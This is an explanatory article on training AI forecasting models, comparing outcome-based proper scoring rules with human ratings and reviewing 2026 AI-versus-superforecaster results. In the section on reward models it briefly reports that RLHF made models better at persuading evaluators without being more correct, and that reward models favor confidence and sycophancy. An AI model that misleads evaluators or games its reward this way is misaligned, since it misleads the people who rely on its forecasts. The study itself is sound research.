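# Proper Scoring Rules and Human Ratings as Training Signals for Forecasting Models

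## Forecasting models, scoring rules and human ratings

A forecasting model is a language model that reads a question about a future event and answers with a probability. Developers can improve such a model by training it on a reward, a number that measures how good each answer was. Once the outcome is known, a formula can compute the reward by comparing the forecast with what happened. People can also supply the reward by rating how accurate or well reasoned the forecast looks. These two rewards can train a model to behave differently, because a forecast that looks careful may score badly against the outcome, and a careless one may score well.

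The scoring formulas are much older than language models. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) trace them to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a scoring method that dishonest forecasters could not game. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting tournament, still uses Brier's formula. Metaculus, another forecasting platform, uses a logarithmic formula that goes back to Good in 1952.

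### One question from wording to reward

In spring 2026, Metaculus gave AI bots about 300 questions to forecast. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) gives as a typical example the question of whether the AI company Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on May 1, 2026. The US government can apply this label to a supplier.

A bot starts with a question's title, some background, and resolution criteria that define what counts as Yes. It also needs evidence, so Metaculus's own bots ran a news search and placed a summary of the results under the question, along with the day's date. In a shared prompt, Metaculus asked the bots for the time left, the outcome if nothing changed, one scenario that ends in No and one that ends in Yes, and reminded them that the world changes slowly most of the time. The last line of each answer was the forecast, a probability between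 0 and 100%, and the text before it was the rationale.

In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) define the task as estimating P(Z = 1 | I), where Z is 1 if the question resolves Yes and I is the information available before the forecast date. The condition on I is important in training because an answer that draws on anything published later is not a forecast, even if it scores well.

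The supply chain question resolved Yes. If a model had answered 70%, its Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome, would be (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Lower scores are better, so a trainer uses the negative of the score, −0.09, as the reward. If the question had resolved No, the reward for the same answer would have been −0.49.

Reinforcement learning repeats this sequence on one question after another. For each question, the model produces several rollouts, which differ because the software picks each next word partly at random. One may end at 55%, another at 70% and another at 90%. A program scores each final probability against the outcome. An update to the model's weights then makes the words of the better-scoring rollouts slightly more likely and those of the worse-scoring rollouts slightly less likely. (GRPO, a common version of the method, compares each rollout with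 the others on the same question.) No one supplies a correct rationale, or even a correct probability. The reward depends only on the final probability, so sloppy reasoning that ends at 70% gets the same reward as sound reasoning that ends at 70%.

### Rating, forecasting and resolving

People can enter this loop in three different capacities, and the phrase "human feedback" blurs them.

A human rating is a person's opinion of a forecast, formed without using the outcome. The rater reads the forecast, usually with its rationale, and either scores it or says whether it is better than another. For the Anthropic question, a rater might choose between a 70% forecast with a cautious page of argument and a 90% forecast with a crisp paragraph.

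Ten professional forecasters from Metaculus, the "Pros", gave their own probabilities on 99 of the spring questions so that the platform could compare the bots with them. A trainer could also use such probabilities as proxy labels, which are training targets that stand in for outcomes nobody knows yet.

A resolver decides whether the event happened, using the stated criteria. On May 1, the resolver had to establish whether the designation was in force, and their opinion of anyone's forecast had no bearing on the answer. Resolvers also annul questions that they decide have no usable answer, as Metaculus did with 30 of its 327 spring questions.

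The distinction matters because errors in each job spread differently. A rater who likes crisp paragraphs skews the reward toward them on every question. A human forecaster who misjudges Washington passes on a mistake about Washington. A resolver who gets a question wrong flips the outcome for every rollout on that question, which hurts the most accurate rollouts most. In practice the jobs overlap a little. Metaculus picks its Pros for their track record and for a history of describing their rationales clearly, so choosing its human forecasters involves some rating.

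### Proper scoring rules

Write r for the reported probability, y for the outcome (1 for Yes, 0 for No) and S(r, y) for the reward. If the event has probability p, the expected reward for reporting r is

E(r) = p · S(r, 1) + (1 − p) · S(r, 0).

The scoring rule is proper if E(p) ≥ E(r) for every p and every r, so no report has a higher expected score than the true probability. It is strictly proper if equality holds only when r = p. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the same definition for forecasts of any kind. A forecaster who thinks the outcome follows a distribution F gets the best expected score by reporting F. Much of the recent literature reverses the sign, so that lower scores are better. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that "loss function" would be the better name for that version.

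A one-off event such as the Anthropic designation has no obvious "true" probability, but a theorem in the same review helps define p. It considers the average score over many questions, each with its own information. A scoring rule is strictly proper exactly when a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the probability of Yes given the information for each question. So p can stand for the share of Yes answers among all questions on which the model has the same information, and it is different for a model with better evidence.

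Three strictly proper rules turn up again and again. In reward form, for yes/no questions, they are:

- Brier: S(r, y) = −(r − y)²
- Log: S(r, y) = y · ln r + (1 − y) · ln(1 − r)
- Spherical: S(r, y) = [r·y + (1 − r)(1 − y)] / √(r² + (1 − r)²)

*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) gives the Brier reward as 1 − (r − y)². Adding a constant, such as the 1 here, or multiplying by a positive number does not change the best report.

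The proof for the Brier reward is short. Its expected value and the derivative are

E(r) = −p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r²

E′(r) = 2p(1 − r) − 2(1 − p)r = 2(p − r).

The derivative is positive while r is below p, zero at r = p and negative above, so the expected reward has a single peak, at the true probability. Completing the square gives more:

E(r) = −p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

The term p(1 − p) comes from the uncertainty of the event, and no forecaster with the same information can avoid it. The term (r − p)² is the extra expected penalty for reporting r instead of p. *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) calls this squared difference the "divergence" of the Brier score.

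For the log score, the derivative is (p − r) / (r(1 − r)), which also changes sign at r = p. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) sketches a geometric proof for the spherical score. The score's expected value is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the vectors of reported and true probabilities. The cosine is largest when the vectors point the same way, and since each set of probabilities adds up to 1, they point the same way only if they are equal.

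Suppose the true probability is 0.7. The table gives the expected result of six different reports. The Brier column shows a loss, so lower is better; in the other columns, higher is better. The reward in the last column is the probability that the forecast placed on what happened, which looks natural but is not proper.

| Report | Brier loss | Log score | Spherical score | Probability on what happened |
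|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.693 | 0.707 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.22 | −0.632 | 0.749 | 0.54 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | −0.611 | 0.762 | 0.58 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | −0.639 | 0.752 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | −0.765 | 0.729 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | −∞ | 0.700 | 0.70 |

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected Brier loss of 0.21, all of it due to the uncertainty of the event. A forecast of 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.25, because the misreport adds 0.2² = 0.04. In the 70% of cases where the event happens, the overconfident forecast scores better by 0.08 (a loss of 0.01 against 0.09). In the other 30%, it scores worse by 0.32 (0.81 against 0.49). The overconfident forecast therefore gets the better score on most questions, but its less frequent losses are large enough to make it worse on average. A training signal that recorded which forecast scored better on each question,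 but not by how much, would favor 0.9.

The expected value in the last column is p·r + (1 − p)(1 − r), which has no peak at 0.7. It is a straight line in r that slopes upward whenever p is above one half, so the best report is 1. A model trained on this reward would report 1 for anything it considered more likely than not, and 0 for anything it considered less likely. Plain accuracy, which pays 1 if the forecast was on the right side of 50% and 0 if not, has a less obvious flaw. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) uses it as its example of a rule that is proper but not strictly proper. No report has a higher expected score than the true probability, but when p is 0.7, every report from 0.51 to 1 scores equally well, so the reward does not train a model to report 0.7 over the others.

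All strictly proper rules give the best expected score to the same report, but they differ in how much they penalize other reports. In the table, 0.5 and 0.9 are equally far from the true probability. The Brier score treats them alike, the log score favors 0.5, and the spherical score favors 0.9. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) gives the general result that, among imperfect forecasts, the log rule favors errors toward more uncertainty and the spherical rule favors errors toward less. No amount of data removes this difference, and every real model is imperfect, so a trainer who chooses a rule is also choosing which errors to penalize less.

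The rules differ most at the extremes. Brier and spherical rewards are bounded, whereas the log reward falls without limit as the probability assigned to what happened approaches zero. Dimitriadis and colleagues show this with real forecasts of solar flares. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a mean Brier score of 0.184, slightly better than the 0.193 of a system from Trinity College Dublin. On the log score, where lower is also better, the Dublin system had 0.587 and the Korean agency had infinity, which can result from a single event that the agency had declared impossible. The economist Reinhard Selten thought it unacceptable to treat such a slip as "an unforgivable sin". Others may want that severity, for instance when forecasting rare disasters, where the difference between 1% and 0.01% matters a great deal. Under the Brier score, those two forecasts have almost the same loss if the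 disaster occurs (0.9801 and 0.9998).

Savage showed in 1971 that, technicalities aside, every proper rule for yes/no events has the loss φ(y) − φ(r) − φ′(r)(y − r) for some convex function φ, where y is the outcome and r is the reported probability. This loss is the height of the curve φ at y above its tangent at r. If the true probability is p, reporting r instead adds φ(p) − φ(r) − φ′(r)(p − r) to the expected loss, which is the height of the curve at p above the same tangent. A convex curve never dips below its tangents, so the extra loss is never negative, and any convex φ therefore gives a proper rule. For example, φ(t) = t² gives the Brier score, and φ(t) = t ln t + (1 − t) ln(1 − t) gives the log score.

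For questions whose answer is a number, forecasters often use the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier scores for "will the value be at most x?" over all x. It is also strictly proper.

### Calibration, discrimination and the base rate

A mean Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, which users of a forecast care about separately. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Stretching or compressing all the probabilities without changing their order changes calibration but not discrimination, at least by the usual measures.

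The most common summary of calibration in machine learning is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, sort the forecasts into bins, for example 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. Let bin k hold n_k of the n forecasts, with mean forecast r_k and observed frequency o_k. Then

ECE = Σ (n_k / n) · |r_k − o_k|.

The result depends on the choice of bins. Dimitriadis and colleagues avoid this choice by fitting a rising step curve to the data and using its steps as the bins.

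In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score along the same lines. If all forecasts in a bin are equal, and ō is the share of all events that happened, then

mean Brier score = Σ (n_k / n)(r_k − o_k)² − Σ (n_k / n)(o_k − ō)² + ō(1 − ō).

The opening sum is miscalibration, a squared relative of ECE. The sum after the minus sign is discrimination: it grows as the bins differ more from one another in how often their events happened. The remainder, ō(1 − ō), is the uncertainty of the question set and is the same for everyone. (Murphy's own name for the discrimination term was "resolution", which has nothing to do with resolving a question.)

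The formula shows how forecasts can be well calibrated but useless for telling one question from another. In the spring tournament, 33% of the yes/no questions resolved Yes. If a forecaster had known this in advance and reported 33% on every question, all the forecasts would fall into one bin, where the forecast equals the frequency, so ECE would be zero. But that bin's frequency is also the overall frequency, so discrimination would be zero as well, and the Brier score would equal the uncertainty term, 0.33 × 0.67 = 0.221.

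Two hypothetical forecasters can each sort the questions into the same equal halves, one where 6% resolve Yes and one where 60% do. One forecaster reports those frequencies. The other exaggerates and reports 1% and 90%.

| Forecaster | ECE | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% on everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.221 |
| 6% and 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.073 | 0.148 |
| 1% and 90% | 0.175 | 0.046 | 0.073 | 0.194 |

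The exaggerator has the worst ECE of the three forecasters, and the base-rate forecaster ties for the best. The exaggerator still has a comfortably better Brier score than the base-rate forecaster, because its sorting improves the score more than its exaggeration worsens it. A published ECE therefore needs a Brier score or a measure of discrimination beside it, and rewarding low ECE alone could produce a model that reports the base rate. ECE is also harder to use as a training reward because it is defined over a batch of forecasts, whereas a Brier reward can be computed for a single rollout.

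### When a human rating would be proper

The same test applies to a human rating. Let H(r) be the average rating that a forecast of r would get on a question whose true probability is p. The rating is strictly proper if, for every p, H(r) reaches its maximum only at r = p. The test doesn't depend on anything else about the raters, such as their expertise or how much they agree with one another.

What the condition demands becomes clearer with a simple model of a rater. Suppose each rater has a private estimate q of the probability and marks a forecast down by its squared distance from q. With q̄ as the average estimate among raters, the average rating is

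H(r) = −(r − q̄)² − Var(q).

This peaks at q̄, so training on it teaches a model to report the raters' average, which is correct only if it equals the true probability. If the raters average 0.5 on a question where the true probability is 0.7, the trained model reports 0.5 and has an expected Brier loss of 0.25. An outcome-based score doesn't require anyone to know p, because the event itself occurs with probability p.

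Raters may also respond to something other than a report's distance from their own estimate, such as how sure it sounds. If they lean toward Yes on a question and add a small bonus for confidence, c · r, the highest-rated report moves from q̄ to q̄ + c/2. When c is 0.4, the bonus is 0.04 points for every ten percentage points of extra confidence, and the highest-rated report is 0.9 even if q̄ is exactly right at 0.7. How far real raters behave like this, and what they respond to in a rationale, are empirical questions.

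If raters did meet the condition, an average of well-informed ratings would be available the same day and free of the noise in a single outcome. An outcome is one draw, Yes or No, and when p is 0.7 it is No three times in ten. Trainers who use human judgment are betting, in some form, that less noise and no waiting are worth the risk that a forecast other than p gets the highest ratings.

### AI forecasters in late 2026

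By late 2026, the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best people on the kinds of questions used in forecasting tournaments, having caught up within a year. ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still ahead by a modest margin. The best model at the time was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of 0.101.

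The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that the top system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (one-sided p = 0.41). So were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, with p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets, which tend to need more judgment than questions about data series. The institute cautions that it last collected superforecasts in 2024 and that the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation from them.

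Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raises that point and others. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has a stake in the answer, but its objections are specific. Some of the "market" questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered from a database. Good Judgment also says that nobody has examined whether the leading systems forecast independently or mostly repackage market prices, which is the more serious objection for anyone who wants to know about forecasting skill.

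FutureEval, the Metaculus series that included the Anthropic question, avoids the stale baseline because its Pros answer the same questions as the bots in the same season, and the bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten Pros beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was far from statistically significant (two-sided p = 0.935). Points measure the difference in log scores, which on a question that resolves Yes is 100 times the logarithm of one team's probability divided by the other's. On a yes/no question, a lead of 0.26 means giving the actual outcome a probability about a quarter of one percent higher, in relative terms. In the second quarter of 2025, the Pros led by 20.03 points, which by the same calculation means the bots' probabilities for the actual outcome were about 18% lower. Individual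 Pros still took the top four places in the summer of 2026, and six of the top ten, down from nine of ten in the spring.

Open competitions show similar results. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, humans finished first and second, and a bot from the company Preseen finished third, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In August, while the summer cup was still running, AI agents held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans.

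The parity has limits. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if X happens, how likely is Y?") when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Both human and AI forecasters also struggle to predict progress in AI itself. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters of both kinds gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, within the year.

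Many of the leading systems are general models with research tools around them, so these results alone don't show that training on outcomes works. Cassi's pipeline breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for recent material, filters it, collects forecasts from an ensemble of models and has another model weigh their reasoning. The winner of the spring FutureEval tournament called commercial models over the internet and aggregated several runs. Metaculus's own bots, which are identical except for the model and sometimes the search service, also suggest that factors other than training on outcomes matter. In all eight pairs that differed only in how much reasoning the model did, the version with more reasoning scored higher. Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialized forecasters.

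Some entrants train their own models. Torchcast, whose three entries led ForecastBench's preliminary table in July, combines models it has trained with commercial ones in a proprietary system that also gathers evidence and generates several perspectives on each question. Its leaderboard rank therefore does not show how much the training contributed. Measuring that would require testing the same base model before and after outcome-based training, with the same search tools and questions.

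## What human ratings of forecasts measure

Training a model on people's opinions of its forecasts doesn't require waiting for questions to resolve, as training on outcomes does. Developers already use a standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to shape the behavior of chatbots, and it would work on forecasts with few changes. What the model learned would depend on what people respond to when they judge a forecast, and both tournament records and psychology experiments provide evidence about this.

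### From a rating to a reward

No team of raters could read every rollout that reinforcement learning produces. Developers therefore collect a limited number of ratings and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, describe the usual method. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and chooses one. The reward model starts as a copy of a language model, but developers replace the last layer, which normally produces the next word, with one that produces a single number, R(x, y), for an answer y to a prompt x. Training then adjusts the model to minimize

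loss = −ln σ(R(x, y_c) − R(x, y_r)),

where y_c is the answer the rater chose, y_r is the other one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability.

The quantity inside the logarithm is a forecast of the probability that the rater picks y_c. The loss is the log score of that forecast with the sign reversed. Because the log score is strictly proper, the reward model's expected loss is lowest when its forecast equals the true share of raters who would make that choice. Suppose 70% of raters would choose a crisp forecast of 90% over a cautious forecast of 70% on the Anthropic question. The crisp forecast's reward would then exceed the cautious one's by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. So RLHF uses a proper scoring rule to score predictions of raters' choices, and the formula does not include the outcome of the event being forecast.

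If raters give marks on a scale instead, the reward model can learn to predict the average mark. Training then works as it does with outcomes, except that the reward model's output replaces the score. Because the reward model takes the whole answer as input, it can reward a sound rationale as well as a good probability, which a Brier reward can't do. It can also reward features of the text unrelated to either.

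### Ratings and accuracy in a forecasting tournament

Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, compared ratings of forecasters' rationales with accuracy in a geopolitical forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. In the last season, the organizers showed selected rationales as "tips" to forecasters on a parallel platform who had already forecast the same questions. These forecasters rated each tip's usefulness from 1 to 5, following a checklist from the tournament's training materials of habits such as looking for comparable past cases and considering other perspectives. The researchers dropped very short rationales, questions with more than two answers and rationales with fewer than three ratings, which left 58,104 ratings of 5,190 rationales.

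The accuracy of a forecast was measured by comparing its Brier score with that of the recent crowd, the median of the eleven preceding forecasts. This comparison adjusts for the difficulty of the question. An individual forecaster's accuracy was the average of a similar relative score over a season.

The researchers also built an automated alternative to the human raters. They listed sixty reasoning patterns, or "markers", that the literature on judgment links to good or bad forecasting, such as using past data, oversimplifying, or looking only for evidence that confirms a favored outcome. The language model GPT-4o scored every rationale 0, 1 or 2 on each marker. The researchers then fitted a regression on the first three seasons to combine the markers into one score, and applied it to the fourth season.

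The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with accuracy. The last two rows come from a second dataset, the Forecasting Research Institute's Team Dynamics study, whose questions resolved in summer 2025.

| Dataset and level | Number | Human ratings | Markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, per forecast | 5,190 | .07 | .23 |
| Tournament, per forecaster | 141 | .40 | .50 |
| Team Dynamics, per forecast | 42,809 | .19 | .16 |
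| Team Dynamics, per forecaster | 2,221 | .33 | .46 |

A correlation of .07 means that ratings account for about half a percent of the variation in accuracy. The correlation is low partly because single outcomes are noisy, which limits how strongly any measure can correlate with them. But the markers had a correlation of .23 despite the same noise. Averaging over at least ten rationales per forecaster removes much of the noise, and the correlation for ratings was then .40. The remaining gap between ratings and markers was not statistically significant (p = .097), but it was significant when the sample included forecasters with five or more rated rationales (.36 for ratings and .48 for markers, p = .028).

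The raters could recognize a poor forecast but couldn't tell a good one from an excellent one. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by rating. The lowest-rated group had a Brier score 0.10 worse than the crowd's, and the third-lowest group was only 0.05 worse. Within the middle third and the top third, accuracy did not detectably rise with the rating (p = .89 and p = .92). This limits the ratings' usefulness as a training signal, because a model that improves will produce fewer poor rationales, and the ratings will be less informative about the accuracy of the rest.

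Human ratings of forecast rationales partly reflect length. The square root of a rationale's word count correlated with its average rating at .62 and with its accuracy at −.03. When length and all the markers were used together to predict ratings, length had the largest weight. When the same features were used to predict accuracy, the largest weight was a negative one on extreme confidence, meaning statements that an event "will" or "will not" happen. Raters gave that feature almost no weight. The patterns they liked were, on the whole, the ones that went with accuracy, but they gave far too much weight to some and too little to others.

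Raters also disagreed with one another. Among pairs who had rated at least 100 of the same rationales, the average correlation was .33. Averaging more raters can reduce this disagreement, but it doesn't remove preferences that raters share, and it makes those preferences easier to learn. The markers and length together predicted average ratings at .74, much better than they predicted accuracy, so a reward model would probably learn easily to give high scores to long, factual-sounding rationales.

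The comparison was somewhat unfair to the raters, who saw only the rationale, whereas GPT-4o also saw the probability. The raters therefore could not check whether the forecast and the rationale agreed, which was the marker with the largest positive weight. The researchers had also fitted the marker score to past outcomes but left the ratings unadjusted. Correcting the ratings for length in the same way might have narrowed the gap.

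The Team Dynamics results are another reason not to treat .07 as typical. Participants in that study rated how helpful a rationale was for updating their own forecasts, which were numerical ranges instead of probabilities. For individual forecasts, the ratings predicted accuracy slightly better than the markers did, and accuracy kept rising with the rating even in the top third. How well ratings track accuracy may therefore depend heavily on what raters mean by "good" and what they want the rationale for. The ratings still correlated most strongly with length, at .53.

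### How people judge the number

The tournament raters never saw a probability, so evidence of how people judge one has to come from other experiments. Many of these experiments also tell participants the outcome, so the judgments are not human ratings in the strict sense. They are still useful because they suggest that people don't judge forecasts the way a scoring rule does, even when they know the outcome. A trainer who tells raters what happened may therefore not fix the problem.

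Naborn (2024), working with Jonathan Bogard, asked 164 people about two election forecasts. One pundit predicted that Smith would win by 9 points, and the other that Jones would win by 1. Smith won by 3. The second pundit was off by 4 points and the first by 6, but people preferred the first, who had picked the winner, by 0.58 standard deviations (0.5 is conventionally a medium effect). In a second experiment, 443 people judged forecasts of a basketball score at either halftime or full time. The preference for the forecaster who had picked the winner was weaker at halftime, when being ahead mattered less.

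People who care only about who wins can reasonably prefer a forecaster who picked the winner to one who came closer on the score. That preference is a mistake if it leads them to trust the wrong forecaster next time. In a simulation with professional American football forecasts, Naborn found that forecasters who had picked the winner were about 4% less likely to pick the next one than forecasters who had been closer on the score. Rewarding a model for picking the winner has the same flaw as rewarding it for plain accuracy.

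People can rate the same forecast differently depending on how it is worded. Yeung (2014), in *Framing effect in evaluation of others' predictions*, told 112 people about a student who had predicted a football game between universities A and B, which B won. Some read that the student had given B a 30% chance of winning, others that the student had given A a 70% chance. These forecasts are equivalent, and both have a Brier score of 0.49. On a nine-point scale of accuracy, people rated the first version 4.91 and the second 3.34 (d = 0.97). About half of those who read the second version called the prediction wrong, compared with a fifth of those who read the first. Yeung found effects of similar size among 75 students in Beijing (d = 1.02) and among 133 people who judged an election forecast worded as 80% or, equivalently, 20% (d = 0.96). The effect persisted even among people who saw both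 versions and agreed that they meant the same thing.

Before they know the outcome, people tend to think a forecaster who gives a team a 70% chance of winning is more confident, more thorough and more trustworthy than one who gives it a 30% chance. They judge the forecast by the probability it gives to the named event, so they mistake 30% for hesitation, when it is a fairly confident forecast that the other team will win.

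A reward with this bias would train a model to give contradictory forecasts. If raters think team A has a 70% chance of winning, the confidence bonus of 0.4 · r from the earlier example leads them to rate 0.9 highest for "Will A win?" For "Will A lose?" their estimate is 0.3, and they rate 0.5 highest. The trained model would give two mutually exclusive outcomes a combined probability of 1.4. A developer could easily check for this by asking the model both versions of every question.

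INFORMS's *People Care More About Being Right Than Avoiding Mistakes, New Study Finds* (2026) summarizes sixteen studies by Berkeley Dietvorst of the University of Chicago. Participants often preferred the prediction with the best chance of being exactly right over one with a smaller expected error. Their satisfaction dropped sharply when a prediction went from perfect to slightly wrong, and much less as the error grew further. On a yes/no question, only forecasts of 0% and 100% can be exactly right. Suppose raters who know the outcome deduct the square root of a forecast's distance from it. If the true probability is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 would lose 0.63 points on average, and a forecast of 1 would lose only 0.30. Because the deduction grows fastest when the error is small, these ratings would reward overconfidence even though they always favor the forecast closer to the outcome. This calculation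 extends Dietvorst's result to probabilities, which may not elicit the same reaction.

The evidence on confidence is more mixed. People tend to treat a confident adviser as a competent one, which psychologists call the "confidence heuristic." Stavrova and Evans (2019), in *Examining the trade-off between confidence and optimism in future forecasts*, tested whether a more optimistic forecast could override this tendency. They asked 144 people to imagine owning a clothing business and to rate their preference between two analysts from 1 to 9, with higher numbers favoring the more certain analyst. The average rating was 6.61 when the more certain analyst also predicted better sales. It fell to 5.31 (d = 0.60) when the more certain analyst predicted worse sales, a rating not statistically different from indifference.

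This result did not hold up in a later experiment with new numbers and 230 people in the owner's role, where the averages were 6.47 and 6.49. People preferred the more certain analyst whether or not that analyst brought good news, though they found an analyst who brought bad news less warm. The preference for certainty therefore looks more robust than the preference for optimism.

Stavrova and Evans also put 133 people in the analyst's position and had them choose between two forecasting methods. When the more certain method gave the gloomier forecast, their preference for it fell from 7.66 to 4.60 (d = 1.44), a much larger shift than the one among clients. They overestimated how much their audience preferred good news and adjusted their forecasts to suit. When a forecasting model is trained, a reward model scores every answer, so the training relies on those scores instead of a guess about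 the audience.

In other experiments, people responded well to advisers who expressed uncertainty. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) ran twelve studies with 17,615 participants, who earned money for predicting sports results, other people's survey answers or deaths from COVID-19. Each participant saw an adviser's best guess, with or without a confidence interval. In all but one study, people were more likely to follow the advice when it included the interval, though the difference was not always significant. Palmeira and Heath (2025) found that reflective thinkers regard moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation is very certain.

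These findings may conflict less than they seem to. An interval adds information around a best guess without changing it. A yes/no forecast is a single probability, so a rater who wants more certainty can only get it from a number closer to 0 or 1. This work suggests that a trainer could recruit raters who think reflectively and let the rationale express uncertainty about the evidence separately from the probability.

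### What models learn from a reward model

People's preferences reach the forecaster only through the reward model, which can add its own biases. Leng and colleagues compared language models before and after training on human preferences. Each model answered multiple-choice questions and then gave a confidence score from 0 to 10. The scores covered a wide range of the scale before the training but clustered near the top afterward.

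To find out why, the researchers attached random confidence scores to answers in a standard test set and ran them through reward models. The models consistently gave higher rewards to a copy of an answer with a score from 7 to 10 than to a copy of the same answer with a score from 0 to 3, even when the test set marked that answer as the worse of its pair. Preference data rarely contain explicit confidence scores, so raters are unlikely to have taught this directly. The models had probably generalized from confident-sounding prose.

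Leng and colleagues also proposed two repairs. One retrains the reward model on answers with confidence scores attached, so that it favors high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. On a set of school math problems, this cut the trained model's expected calibration error by 6.44 percentage points. The other repair removes the confidence score from the answer, computes the reward R̂ without it, and then pays

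R̂ + 2(R̂ − m)(s − 0.5),

where m is a running average of past rewards and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. Confidence now raises the reward of an above-average answer and lowers that of a below-average one. This also reduced calibration error, but it would not be a good reward for a forecaster. The formula is a straight line in s, so the best-paid confidence is always 0 or 1. And R̂ is still the reward model's opinion of the answer, with no check against the truth.

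Those experiments used reward models from 2024, and newer ones have the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the one at the top of a leading benchmark. The study added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some short answers. All five models gave wrong answers higher rewards without the hedge than with it. When the correct answer had the hedge, the models' accuracy at telling right answers from wrong ones fell by 22.6% on average. The test questions had known answers, in subjects such as arithmetic and general knowledge, where a competent model often has no reason to hedge. In forecasting, a probability well short of certainty is often the right answer, so the same bias could do more damage.

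The preference for long answers has changed more. Fein and colleagues had a language model pad correct solutions to math problems from about 170 words to about 480. An older reward model chose the correct solution over a wrong one far more often when it was padded, but several newer models chose it less often when it was padded. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers and had overcorrected, so the models now rated some long correct answers below short wrong ones.

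Penalizing length, as a trainer might well do after reading the tournament results, strips out hedges because they take up words. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that this pushes the model toward stating more confidence. The paper did not test that step directly, but in its one experimental setup, the penalty was followed by lower accuracy and by confidence scores that were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

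Fein and colleagues had more success with a change inside the reward model. They averaged its internal activations over hedged answers, subtracted the average over blunt ones, and removed the resulting direction from the model's calculations. This reduced the penalty on hedging in all five models. The models then favored blunt answers on questions they could judge correctly and favored hedged answers on questions they got wrong, which is roughly what someone training a forecaster would want. The same method worked for length but not for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. It also requires the developer to know which bias to look for.

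In 2024, Wen and colleagues found that RLHF made language models better at persuading human evaluators that their answers were right without making the answers more correct. Fein and colleagues tested reward models, not human evaluators, so their results don't show whether today's models still mislead people this way. But reward models still reward confidence and sycophancy, and those rewards could produce this behavior.

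Stated confidence also remains a poor guide to accuracy in some of the newest models. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on the narrow task of guessing an author's age. In five of them, stated confidence either gave no information about whether the answer was correct or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Human ratings alone can't explain this. The paper cites Xie and colleagues (2026), who found that models trained to imitate examples tend toward calibrated confidence, whereas several methods that optimize a reward produce overconfidence. One of these methods is GRPO, which developers also use with rewards that involve no human opinion.

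### What a rater can catch

Ratings still have advantages over outcomes. The most obvious is speed, since a rater can judge a forecast on the day the model makes it, even if the forecast is for a date years away.

A rater can also see how the model arrived at its number. Suppose a model misreads the Anthropic question and argues about whether the government will ever announce a designation, when the question is whether one will be in force on May 1. It answers 90%, the question resolves Yes, and the model receives a better Brier reward than a careful answer of 70% would. A rater with the resolution criteria could quickly spot the mistake. A rater could also notice when a rationale cites a news report that doesn't exist or reaches a good number by guessing.

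Reading a forecaster's rationale can reveal bad forecasting on the first question, while detecting it from outcomes takes many questions. If the true probability is 0.7 on every question, a forecaster who reports 0.7 beats one who reports 0.9 by an average of 0.04 in Brier score. The difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.18, so the average advantage reaches twice its standard error only after about (2 × 0.18/0.04)², or a little over 80, independent questions.

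A forecaster's track record is a weak predictor of the accuracy of a single forecast. In the tournament, a forecaster's accuracy in the previous season was the best predictor of their accuracy over the next (.70), but it correlated at only .13 with the accuracy of an individual forecast. The marker score for that forecast's rationale correlated at .16. So the rationale contains information that the forecaster's history doesn't, and the Team Dynamics raters extracted about as much of it as the markers did.

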